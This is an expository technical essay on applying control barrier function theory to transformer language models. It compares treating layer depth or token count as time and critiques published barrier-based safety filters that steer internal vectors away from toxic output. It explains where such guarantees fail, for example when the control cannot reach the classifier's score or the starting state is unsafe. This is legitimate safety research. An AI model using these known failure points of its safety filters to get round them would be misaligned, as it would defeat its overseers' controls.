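# What counts as state and time when barrier theory is applied to transformer language models

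## Barrier theorems and transformer generation: the background

Barrier functions are a tool from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Engineers use them to prove that a system that starts in a safe condition will remain in one. For example, they can prove that a car on cruise control will keep its distance from the car ahead, or that a walking robot will land its foot on a stepping stone. The method is appealing because engineers only need to check an inequality at every point where the system might be, without working out where it will go.

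In the last few years, control theorists have turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two fields as converging faster from 2023 onward, but calls the work fragmented. Most evidence that a language model is safe is statistical, such as the share of harmful requests it refused in a test. A barrier theorem is appealing for AI safety because it would hold for every case that meets its assumptions, including requests nobody thought to test.

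A barrier theorem is about a state that changes over time, and it isn't clear what the state and time are in a language model. For a car, the state can be its position and speed, and time is what a clock measures. A language model has layers that run one after another, a text that grows token by token, a conversation that goes back and forth, and a large store of intermediate numbers. Several of these could count as state or time.

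In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use a vector from inside the model as the state, and time advances one step per token. The barrier function is a neural network that they train on safe and unsafe responses. They use the continuous-time theory and approximate the rate of change by the difference between two successive vectors. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. Other researchers have made different choices, and whether the theorem still applies depends on the choice.

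### States, clocks and safe sets

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the current input, determine what the system does next, or the probabilities of what it does next if chance is involved. A car's position alone is not a state, because a parked car and a car passing the same spot at 100 kilometres an hour will be in different places a second later. Position and speed together come much closer. The clock is the index along which the state evolves. For a car, that is physical time, but the mathematics works just as well with a count of steps.

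Barrier theory describes the safe set, the set of acceptable states, with a single function h. A state x is safe if h(x) ≥ 0 and lies on the boundary if h(x) = 0. *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), uses h = D − τv for a car following another, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed, and τ is the shortest acceptable headway in seconds. If τ is 2 seconds and the speed is 20 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 40 metres. If the gap is 55 metres, then h = 15, which is the remaining margin in metres.

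A set is forward invariant if a system that starts anywhere in the set never leaves it. Ames and colleagues define safety as forward invariance. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), uses a slightly different definition. It specifies a set of possible starting states and a set of unsafe states, and counts the system as safe if no trajectory leads from the first set to the second. This requirement is weaker because it ignores safe states that the system could never reach. In practice the proof still uses an invariant set, one that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones.

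### The barrier condition in continuous time

Suppose the state follows a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x). The oldest result, Nagumo's from the 1940s, is that the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point on its boundary, where h = 0. This holds because a continuous path must pass through the boundary to leave the set, and h is not falling there.

Prajna and Jadbabaie brought barrier functions to the verification of machines in 2004, when they proposed the barrier certificate in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B with the opposite sign to h. B is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it never increases along any path the system can take. Since B starts at or below zero and never increases, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

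Their system also has a disturbance d, an input that the safety mechanism does not choose, such as a gust of wind. The condition on the derivative has to hold for every state and every value of d in a stated range. They extend the method to systems whose state can jump as well as change continuously. Finding such a B is hard, and Prajna and Jadbabaie say that even checking a proposed B is hard in general. Their computer method works best when polynomials describe the system, and people do not describe transformers that way.

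A check made only at the boundary can pass even though the state leaves the safe set. Take dx/dt = 1 and h(x) = −x³, so that the safe set is x ≤ 0. Then dh/dt = −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the check passes, but the state still moves through zero and out of the safe set. Nagumo's theorem rules this example out by requiring that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. Ames and colleagues note in 2019 that an earlier paper of theirs had relied on this requirement without stating it. The same example, with B = x³, satisfies the first theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie as printed, because that theorem checks the derivative only where B = 0 and allows it to be zero there. Prajna's thesis, a year later, fixes this by requiring a strictly negative derivative at those points. The problem matters in practice when h is a trained neural network, because nobody knows in advance where its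 gradient vanishes.

Checking the derivative everywhere avoids the problem and creates another. If h may never fall, a car with a large margin can never give any of it up: it could not close from 100 metres to 90 at constant speed, though both are perfectly safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the condition to the form that most later work uses. In its simplest version it reads

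dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α a positive constant.

Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary. This is enough to keep h positive if it starts positive. The derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes zero or positive, so e^(αt)h never falls. Hence h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0), which means h can shrink by a fixed proportion in each unit of time without ever reaching zero. The general version replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

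The converse also holds for a bounded safe set with a well-behaved boundary. If such a set is forward invariant, some function of this kind satisfies the condition, so the relaxed test can in principle certify every invariant set of this type. The converse can fail for unbounded sets, and the 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues contains a two-dimensional counterexample.

### The condition one step at a time

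Many systems move in steps, with a rule that takes the present state to the next one. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the theory over to this case and applied it to steering a two-legged robot among moving obstacles. The condition they introduced, in the form that Freire and Nicotra (2023), in *Systematic Design of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions using Maximal Output Admissible Sets*, restate, limits how far h may fall in one step. Rearranged, it is

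h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so it stays nonnegative if the start was safe. This requires γ to be at most 1, because a larger γ would make 1 − γ negative and the inequality would then permit a step out of the safe set.

For example, let the state be a single number x, with h(x) = 1 − x, so that x is safe up to 1. Suppose x = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. Then h is 0.4, the next h must be at least 0.2, and the next x can be at most 0.8. If x increases as much as allowed at each step, it goes from 0.6 to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.95, and never exceeds 1. A stricter γ of 0.1 would allow x to reach only 0.64 on the first step, while γ = 1 would allow it to reach 1 immediately.

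At γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. Freire and Nicotra show that this is necessary and sufficient for invariance. A smaller γ therefore adds nothing to the guarantee when the model of the system is perfect, but it makes the system approach the boundary more gradually, which helps when the model is slightly inaccurate.

A state that moves in steps can jump over the boundary from deep inside the safe set, so the condition has to hold at every safe state, not just at the boundary. With steps, h also no longer needs to be differentiable, only continuous, which makes it easy to combine several constraints by taking the smallest of their margins.

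The continuous and stepwise conditions are not quite interchangeable, although people often treat them that way. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) treat control of a continuous system by a controller that acts only at separate instants as a distinct problem. The result also changes when the next state is partly random, in which case the usual theorem bounds the probability of leaving the safe set.

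### Control barrier functions and the smallest correction

So far the system has simply run. Most systems of interest have an input that somebody can choose, and the question becomes whether some choice keeps the system safe. The standard setting is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f is what the system does by itself and u is the input, which acts through g. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state in a region that contains the safe set, at least one permitted u achieves dh/dt ≥ −αh. The main theorem in Ames and colleagues then says that any controller which always picks one of these inputs, and which varies smoothly enough with the state (the technical term is Lipschitz continuous), keeps the system in the safe set. There is a bonus. Because the condition also holds somewhat outside the safe set, where h is negative, it makes h rise there. A system that noise has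 knocked out will head back.

Usually there is already a controller that does its job well but is not always safe. Call its proposal k(x). The standard remedy is a safety filter, which finds the input u closest to k(x) among those that satisfy the condition. By the chain rule, dh/dt is affine in u, so the filter minimises a squared distance under a linear constraint. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very fast. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues mentions robot controllers of this type that run 200 to 1,000 times a second.

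With one constraint and no limits on u there is even a formula. Write a for the gradient of h times g(x), which measures how strongly each component of the input moves h. Write r for the shortfall, the amount by which the proposal k(x) misses the required dh/dt. If there is no shortfall, the filter passes k(x) through unchanged. Otherwise

u = k(x) + r·a/‖a‖².

The filter corrects the input in the direction that raises h most effectively, and only by enough to meet the bound. To apply this to the small case above, let the next x be x + u, with x = 0.6 as before. If the controller proposes u = 0.3, x would become 0.9, which is over the limit of 0.8, so the filter cuts the input to 0.2. If the controller proposes 0.1, the filter leaves it unchanged.

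In discrete time the program is often harder to solve. The constraint involves h at the next state, which may depend on u in a complicated way, and Agrawal and Sreenath found that the filter is in general a nonlinear program. It reduces to a quadratic program when the next state is linear in u and the safe set and the set of permitted inputs are bounded by flat faces.

The formula also shows how a filter can fail. If a is zero, the input has no immediate effect on h, so no correction is large enough. The same thing can happen in discrete time, as in one of Freire and Nicotra's test systems. A body moves along a line in steps of a tenth of a second. It must keep its position between −1 and 1, and its acceleration cannot exceed 1.5 in either direction. Suppose it is at 0.95 with a velocity of 1. At the next step it will be at 1.05 whatever acceleration the controller picks, even without the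 limit, because acceleration changes the velocity first and the position only a step later. The limit can also make failure unavoidable from further back. From 0.8 at the same velocity, the next position is 0.9, which is safe, and an unlimited brake could hold the body there. With the hardest braking allowed, it is past 1 after three steps. The function "1 minus the distance from the centre" is therefore not a control barrier function, even though it correctly separates safe positions from unsafe ones.

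Freire and Nicotra call such a function a candidate. It marks the unsafe states, but nobody has shown that the system can keep it from going negative. They report that people commonly use candidates, and that the filter's program may then have no solution. In their second test, a model of an F-16's pitch motion, they wrote down six natural-looking candidates and, for one setting of the underlying controller, found no values of γ that kept the program solvable.

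A smaller safe set fixes this. Ames and colleagues describe one way to build it from a known evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking. They define h(x) as the smallest margin that would occur if the system began the manoeuvre at x and continued it. A state then counts as safe only if the manoeuvre would still work from there. For the body on the line, h now depends on speed.

The distinction matters for language models because the natural source of h is a safety classifier, a program that labels text or internal vectors as harmful or harmless. A good classifier is a good candidate, but whether it is also a barrier function depends on how the model's state changes and how the control can affect it. Accuracy on labelled examples is no evidence about either.

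### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers or close relatives of them. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes their equations in the notation of control and signal processing, which makes them easy to compare with a barrier theorem. The equations need only two indices, the layer (from 1 to a fixed number L) and the token's position in the text.

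The first step splits the text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each entry. In Llama-3, a widely used open model, this vector has 4,096 components. We write r(0, t) for the embedding of the token at position t.

Each layer then computes an update from the vectors below it and adds the update on:

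r(ℓ, t) = r(ℓ−1, t) + update from r(ℓ−1, 1), …, r(ℓ−1, t).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The update combines a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, with attention, which brings in information from other positions. For attention, the layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it takes the inner product of the query at t with the key at each position s, which gives a score for each s. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses them to average the values. In a decoder-only model attention is causal, meaning that s runs only up to t, so no position receives anything from later tokens.

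After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the newest position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are divided by a number called the temperature, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. If there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and 87%, 12% and under 2% at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The user's prompt is the first part of the sequence, and Krishnamurthy remarks that it has no special status once generation starts.

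Transformer generation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The computation runs up one column from bottom to top, then the choice of a token starts a new column on the right, where the process repeats. Information moves up and to the right, never to the left. The grid has two clocks. The depth clock counts layers within a column and stops at L. The token clock counts columns, and the architecture sets no particular limit on it. A conversation adds a slower turn clock, which counts exchanges between user and model. Researchers who edit a model's internal vectors also use an artificial clock called steering time, which measures how far a single edit has pushed a vector.

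Because information never moves to the left, a new token doesn't alter the columns before it. The software can therefore compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. Krishnamurthy interprets this cache as a state in the control-theory sense. If S(t) is the cache after t tokens, then S(t) and the next token fully determine S(t+1). The only randomness in generation is in the choice of token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) states the same thing as a formal proposition and calls the cache an exact internal state.

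The cache determines how the model will process the next token, whatever that token is. The next token's probabilities also depend on the final-layer vector at the newest position, which the cache does not contain. A complete state is therefore the newest token together with the cache of all earlier tokens, because one forward pass can compute the newest token's cache entries and final-layer vector from these.

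This state is exact but awkward, because it grows with every token. Its size is proportional to the number of layers, the width of the vectors and the length of the text, and for long texts in large models it runs to gigabytes. Some newer designs reduce this growth. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes Kimi-Linear-48B, in which only 7 layers store an entry for every token, with 576 numbers in each entry. The other 20 layers each keep one block of 32 × 128 × 128 numbers, whatever the length of the text. The fixed part of the state therefore holds about 10.5 million numbers, but the state still grows by about 4,000 numbers per token, and the growing part overtakes the fixed part after about 2,600 tokens.

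### What a choice of state and clock has to supply

To apply a barrier theorem to transformer generation, one has to specify what counts as the state and what counts as time, and then show six things about them.

1. The state determines its successor. Given the state and the current input, the next state has to follow, or at least its odds. If two situations share a "state" and then go different ways, as the parked car and the speeding car do, an inequality in terms of that state proves nothing about what happens next. The cache with the newest token passes this test, and so does the full text. A single vector from one layer needs an argument.

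2. The function h has a fixed domain. The theorems take one function on one space, and the cache moves to a larger space with every token. Somebody has to define h for every length at once, or replace the cache with a summary state of fixed size and then go back to the first requirement.

3. The dynamics are of the kind the theorem assumes. The continuous theorem needs a differential equation whose right-hand side is regular enough to give each starting state one path. The discrete theorem needs a rule from each state to the next. If the next token is random, neither applies as it stands.

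4. The condition holds over the whole safe set and for every admissible input. This is where a theorem parts company with a benchmark. Prajna and Jadbabaie require their inequality for every combination of state and disturbance, and ten thousand successful tests establish it at ten thousand points. For a chatbot the admissible inputs may include anything a user can type.

5. The starting state is safe. Forward invariance is a promise about systems that begin with h ≥ 0. The result that a system outside the set will head back helps only within the region where the condition still holds, and it does not undo what happened on the way. In a language model the prompt sets the starting state, and the person who writes the prompt may be the one the safety mechanism is there to stop.

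6. The control is strong enough to act. At every safe state some permitted input has to keep the bound, and the input has to reach h in time, which the acceleration of the body at 0.95 did not. A method that edits internal vectors, as Tran and colleagues do, has a very different reach from one that can only veto tokens, and for each of them somebody has to show that a permitted correction always exists.

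## Depth as time: the residual stream read as a differential equation

The layer equation of a transformer has the same form as a standard recipe for solving differential equations on a computer. To follow dx/dt = F(x, t), the simplest method, Euler's, computes the rate of change at the present x and moves in that direction for a short time Δt:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · F(x(t), t).

Now let x(ℓ) be the residual-stream vectors of all token positions at layer ℓ, stacked into one long list, and let F(x, ℓ) be the update that the next layer adds. Then

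x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + F(x(ℓ), ℓ),

which is an Euler step with Δt = 1. Li, Du and colleagues (2022), in *ODE Transformer*, conclude that a forward pass is Euler's method run for several steps. From here on t stands for depth, and the state x moves along a curve from the embedded prompt to the final layer.

The match in form proves little, because any rule that takes x to a new x can be written as "x plus a change". Treating depth as time is informative only if the changes are small and vary smoothly from one layer to the next. Li and colleagues warn that the approximation is good only when the weights change slowly with depth, and that language models learn quite different weights in different layers, especially near the input. How much a finite number of layers weakens a barrier guarantee is a separate problem, and for now we assume the differential equation holds.

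A layer also has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and the second works on the output of the first. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural ODE Interpretation of Transformer Layers*, point out that this is a recognised way of solving a single equation, Lie–Trotter splitting, in which F is a sum of two terms and the solver applies one and then the other. Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025), in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, combine both parts into one F for decoder-only models.

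### From residual networks to particles

Researchers applied this idea to residual networks before they applied it to transformers. These networks, first built for image recognition, also add each layer's output to its input, and in 2017 and 2018 several groups noticed that this resembles Euler's method. The continuous versions are called neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs.

A transformer carries one vector per token through its layers, rather than the single vector of a residual network, and attention makes the motion of each depend on the others. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, therefore treat the tokens as particles that pull on one another. Normalisation usually divides each token's vector by its length and then multiplies each component by a trained number, which puts the result on an ellipsoid. Geshkovski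 and colleagues simplify this to a sphere, leave out the feed-forward networks, and mostly set the query, key and value matrices to the identity.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle and each token is an angle. If attention spreads its weight evenly, the equation in Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, gives for two tokens

dθ₂/dt = ½ sin(θ₁ − θ₂).

The second token turns towards the first, and it turns fastest when the two are at right angles. This is a case of the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe oscillators that synchronize.

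The main results in this line of work are about clustering. In three or more dimensions, from almost every starting position, all tokens of the simplified model converge to a single point as t goes to infinity. An earlier paper by the same group, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), keeps the weights constant over depth and finds that the initial tokens determine where the clusters form. Real models have a finite number of layers, typically 10 to 100 according to *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025). In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens quickly form several clusters, which merge only much later. A barrier theorem is better suited to real models than a convergence theorem because it applies at every moment, including the last layer.

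Some practical evidence supports this reading. Li and colleagues replaced the Euler step inside each block with more accurate solvers and got better machine translation. Lauga and colleagues treated every second layer of a 12-layer model as a coarser solution of the same equation, trained the coarse models for part of the time, and reached the same training loss with 44% less computation. The theory would also suggest copying each trained layer's weights into the skipped layer beside it. But they judged that this would lose too much information in a model with a dozen layers, compared with the thousands in earlier work on residual networks, so they moved the skipped layer only a quarter of the way towards the new weights.

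The control theorist Pakniyat (2026), who showed that the key-value cache is an exact internal state, also criticises the continuous models for often leaving out the feed-forward networks, which hold over two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings. Pakniyat further complains that control papers routinely confuse the pass through the layers with the generation of tokens.

### Why depth is an attractive clock

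In a recent version of the depth reading, *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the discrete layers as a time-varying system with a finite horizon L. After the software embeds the prompt, the layers receive no further outside input. Each state exactly determines the next, and whoever runs the model knows the weights involved.

Treating depth as time meets two of the requirements for a barrier theorem better than any other clock. Each state fully determines the next, because the model samples a token only after the last layer. The domain of h is also fixed, since the number of tokens stays the same during a pass. For a 1,000-token prompt in Llama-3, with 4,096 numbers per token, the state has about 4.1 million numbers at every layer. A hostile user also cannot intervene during the pass, because everything they typed is already in the starting state.

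The equation is known, but Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that the maps are so high-dimensional and nonlinear that one can rarely predict or certify the behaviour by inspection. They therefore add a control input before each layer to steer the behaviour.

### A barrier function with one controlled token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, prove barrier theorems for this kind of steering. Their model keeps the ellipsoid and puts the feed-forward networks back in. A text of k tokens is a set of k points y₁, …, y_k on the ellipsoid of vectors with yᵀWy = 1, where W is a fixed positive-definite matrix. For every token but the first,

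dy_i/dt = attention term + feed-forward term,

with both terms projected so that the motion stays on the surface. The first token moves differently. Silvestre and colleagues disconnect it from the layers and let a controller drive it:

dy₁/dt = u, projected in the same way.

They compare this to prefixing, which puts text before a prompt to steer the model away from toxic output. Here the prefix is a single token whose vector the controller changes as it passes through the layers. Controlling only one token keeps the intervention small. Because u enters the equation linearly, a safety filter would again be a quadratic program.

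The safe set concerns the last token, since the model predicts the next token from its vector. A toxicity classifier takes the text so far and the current y_k, and scores the sentence that would result from adding the token that y_k predicts. The text so far does not change during a pass, so the score is a function h₀(y_k) of the last vector alone. With a tolerated level γ, the barrier function is

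h(y) = γ − h₀(y_k).

#### Why the control acts through the second derivative

The controller moves y₁, and h depends on y_k. Because the last token attends to y₁, the speed of y_k at any instant depends on where y₁ is, but not on how fast y₁ is moving. So the control u does not appear in dh/dt. It changes the position of y₁, which changes the speed of y_k, which changes h. The body on a line in the previous section had the same problem, because its acceleration could not affect its position until a step later.

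The standard remedy is a second function that mixes the margin with its rate of change,

h₁ = dh/dt + αh,

and here u does appear in dh₁/dt. If the controller keeps dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁h₁, then h₁ stays nonnegative, so dh/dt ≥ −αh holds at all times and h stays nonnegative too. (The paper allows general increasing functions in place of the constants α and α₁.)

The drawback is a smaller safe set, because the pass must start with both h ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ 0. For example, if γ is 0.5, the toxicity score is 0.3 and α is 1, then h is 0.2 and the score may be rising at a rate of at most 0.2. If it is rising at 0.3, the state is outside the set even though its toxicity is acceptable.

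#### The theorem and its corollary

Whether some u can always keep the bound depends on a linear map that Silvestre and colleagues call ψ₁, which maps a small movement of the first token to the resulting change in the attention pull on the last. For each attention head, the map has a direct part, because the first token contributes its own value vector, and an indirect part, because moving the token shifts the attention weights. Both parts are multiplied by the last token's attention weight on the first. If attention spreads evenly over the text, that weight is inversely proportional to the text's length, so the controller has to move the first token a thousand times as fast with 1,000 tokens as with one to get the same effect.

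If ψ₁ is surjective, the controller can change the velocity of the last token in every direction along the surface. As long as h₀ is not flat at y_k, one of those directions changes h₁, and an unlimited u can change h₁ by any amount.

- Proposition 3.1: at each fixed depth and state, ψ₁ is surjective for almost every choice of attention weights. The proof examines a determinant that is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, and one example shows that it is not zero everywhere.
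- Theorem 3.1: if ψ₁ is surjective at every depth and every state in an open region D containing the safe set, and h₀ has nonzero slope in D outside the interior of the safe set, then h is a second-order control barrier function.
- Corollary 3.1: for almost every choice of attention weights, the slope condition alone is enough.

The corollary is the main result, and it would be remarkable if it held, because almost any smooth toxicity score would then work for almost any model with one controlled token. The paper contains no experiments and treats controller design as out of scope.

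### Where the argument breaks

By Proposition 3.1, for each fixed state, almost every set of weights works. Theorem 3.1 requires a single set of weights that works for every state, which does not follow. For example, let the weight w and the state x be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the determinant be w − x. For any given x, the determinant is zero only at w = x, so almost every weight works. But no weight works for every x, because the determinant is zero when x equals that weight.

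In a direct follow-up, *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the exceptional weights may depend on the state. They assume surjectivity on a region D instead of deriving it, so their guarantee holds only while the state remains in D.

No weights satisfy the second condition of Theorem 3.1, so the gap is more than a missing step. If we start from a safe state where h₀ is not flat, fix every token but the first, and move the first over the whole ellipsoid, h₁ varies smoothly. Because the ellipsoid is closed and bounded, h₁ reaches a maximum at some position. Small movements of the first token from that position do not change h₁ to first order, so ψ₁ cannot be surjective there. The position is also in the safe set, because its h₁ is at least as large as that of the starting state. The safe set therefore always contains states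 where the control has no immediate effect on h₁.

h₁ is at its maximum in these states, but sometimes that is still not large enough to make them harmless. Attention takes a weighted average, which limits how strongly the first token can pull the last one, however much the controller moves the first token.

In a simple example, two tokens lie on a circle at angles θ₁ and θ₂ from a fixed safe direction. The toxicity score is 1 − cos θ₂ and the threshold is 0.5, as in the simulations of Singh and colleagues, so the last token is safe within 60 degrees of that direction. Attention weights both tokens equally, and the value matrix is the identity. With the scaling that Silvestre and colleagues use, the first token then turns the last at a rate of 0.35 sin(θ₁ − θ₂), which is at most 0.35. The feed-forward network has a constant output that turns the last token away from the safe direction at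 a rate of sin θ₂.

Both tokens start at 30 degrees. The margin h is 0.37 and falls at a rate of 0.25, so with α = 1, h₁ starts at 0.12 and the state is in the safe set. The feed-forward push is 0.5, the strongest possible pull against it is 0.35, and the push grows as the token moves outwards. Even if the controller could always keep the first token in the best position, the last token would pass 60 degrees after about 1.7 units of time. The slope condition holds here. Slightly different attention weights give nearly the same pull, so the set of failing weights has nonzero volume, and Corollary 3.1 is false as stated.

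A weaker result may well be true, with the added condition that, near the boundary, the first token can outweigh everything else that acts on the last token. Whether it can depends on the weights, the prompt and the classifier, and someone would have to check it over the whole boundary. As is usual with barrier functions, the toxicity score is only a candidate until someone proves that it meets the required conditions.

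Even the test for surjectivity at a single state needs correcting. The determinant in Proposition 3.1 treats the first token as if it could move in any direction in the surrounding space, but it can only move along the surface. The paper's example of a nonzero determinant is uniform attention with an identity value matrix. In that example, when two tokens on the circle are at right angles, the pull between them is at its maximum, so a small movement of the first token does not change it to first order. The proposition still holds, because for any given state some other value matrix makes ψ₁ surjective. However, Singh and colleagues use this determinant to certify a deployed model, and it can be nonzero at a state where the controller has no influence.

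### What a controller costs

Singh and colleagues supply the missing controller, which is the smallest correction from the previous section with h₁ in place of h. The formula divides by the square of the control's effect on h₁, so the correction grows without bound as that effect goes to zero. They acknowledge this, and they make no claim about the case where u is bounded.

They also want the last token to keep a distance from the threshold, so their filter adds a penalty that grows to infinity as h falls towards a chosen margin, 0.1 in the tests. They ran 150 simulated passes with two tokens on a circle. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.080 under an ordinary second-order barrier filter and 0.340 under theirs. No run crossed the threshold under either filter, but 1.3% of runs under theirs broke the 0.1 margin guaranteed by the theorem. They suspect that the finite time step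 caused this, since the theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously.

The larger distance required a typical control effort of 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary filter. When Singh and colleagues added a worst-case disturbance of size 0.10 to the control, the last token crossed the threshold in 55% of runs with the ordinary filter and 18% with the new one. At 0.20, the figures were 78% and 65%. This is a fair demonstration that the margin helps in a system whose state is two numbers, and they claim no more than that.

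### Scoring a token with a smooth function

Toxicity is a property of text, and text consists of whole tokens. If the classifier scores the most probable next token, small changes in y_k usually leave that token unchanged but occasionally replace it with another. As a function of y_k, the score is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps where the token changes. But the theory requires a function with two continuous derivatives and a nonzero slope wherever the control has to act.

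Silvestre and colleagues say that a smooth classifier can approximate a less regular one. Singh and colleagues add that if the smooth score is never off by more than η, and the filter keeps a margin larger than η, the true score stays below the threshold. If the true score jumps, the required margin can be large. Any continuous approximation of a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 is off by at least 0.4 near the jump, so with a threshold of 0.5 the filter would have to keep the smooth score below 0.1.

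Averaging the toxicity over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives a smooth function directly, but the guarantee then applies to the average rather than to the token the model produces. Suppose one token has toxicity 0.9 and probability 30%, and another has toxicity 0.1 and probability 70%. The average is 0.34, which is below 0.5, but the model still produces the toxic token 30% of the time.

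### Each new token starts the system again

The theorem covers one pass. The software then picks a token, appends it, and begins a new pass with k + 1 vectors. Silvestre and colleagues describe this restart but do not explore its consequences. The new pass has a larger state space and a new classifier function, because h₀ depends on the text so far. The conditions h ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ 0 must hold again at its first layer. A comfortable margin at the end of one pass does not carry over to the next, so a 500-token reply must meet both conditions at the start of each of its 500 passes.

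It is also doubtful that the starting condition measures anything relevant. At the first layer, the last token's vector is only an embedding that attention has not yet mixed with the rest of the text, so a next token read from it is close to arbitrary. In an illustration by Amo Alonso and Pavone, the choice of next word is still generic at layer 8 and has nearly settled by layer 24. The model chooses the word the user reads from the final layer only, but the barrier condition constrains every layer from the first. An innocent prompt can therefore fall outside the safe set because of a first-layer score that is never used to choose a word.

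Singh and colleagues note that software can check the starting condition before a pass begins. They leave open what to do with a prompt that fails the check, and their simulations use only starts that pass. The system could refuse to answer such a prompt, but then the refusal would provide the safety, and the barrier function would only determine when to refuse.

### Feedback to the first token breaks the cache

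Another drawback, which neither paper discusses, involves the key-value cache. The cache works only because later tokens never affect the vectors at earlier positions, a property that Pakniyat proves for every layer.

A controller that reads the last token and moves the first one passes information backward through the sequence. When a new token arrives, the controller has a different last token to protect, with a different score, so it moves the first token along a different path. Every other position attends to the first, so those positions change too. The stored keys and values of the bottom layer stay valid because they depend only on the embeddings. At the second layer, only the first token's entry changes. From the third layer up, all the stored entries are out of date.

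The software would then have to run the whole text through the layers again for every token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the model computes about 1,500 columns of the grid with a working cache. Without one, it computes 1,000 columns for the first new token, 1,001 for the second and so on, which adds up to about 625,000. Silvestre and colleagues expect a relatively modest increase in computation because the constraints are linear. That estimate is reasonable for the filter's own arithmetic, but it leaves out the loss of the cache.

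A variant that needs less compute would keep the stored entries of the middle positions and compute only the first and last columns for each token. The control would still reach the last token in the same way, with roughly twice the normal compute. But the stored columns would come from passes in which the first token took different paths, so the last token would attend to a mixture of vectors that no single pass could produce. A controller that edits only the newest position, as some layer-by-layer methods can, would avoid this problem.

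## Tokens as time: the text as the state

A barrier on the depth clock has to start afresh with every token. If the clock counts tokens instead, a 500-token reply is a single run of 500 steps, and the obvious candidate for the state is the text so far, including the prompt. Writing x(t) for the text after t tokens, the rule that carries it forward is

x(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ next token,

where ⊕ means "append".

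The case for treating the text as the state and tokens as time is strong. The software actually appends a token and runs the model again, so the steps don't need to approximate a differential equation. Because the weights are fixed, the text determines the probability of every possible next token, which makes it a state in the strict sense. The stepwise theorem needs no derivatives, and texts are separate points, so any function of a text can serve as h, even a classifier that only outputs yes or no. The safety rule is also usually about text, so a filter can append each candidate token and score the result. Silvestre and colleagues, who used depth as time, needed a smooth stand-in for the toxicity score.

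### A growing text or a sliding window

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) use a state of fixed length, the last C tokens, where C is the most the model can read at once. At each step the oldest token drops out, the others move one place to the left, and the new token takes the last place. They mainly ask whether a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning by choosing the prompts. They also ask how a designer could keep it away from toxic meanings, and they mention barrier methods as one option but don't develop one.

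In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) define the state space as the set of token sequences of any length, so the state can grow. At each step, the software appends a token from outside, such as part of a prompt, if there is one, and otherwise a token sampled from the model. They call this "shift-and-grow" dynamics and list it as one of the differences from systems described by differential equations, whose state has a fixed size.

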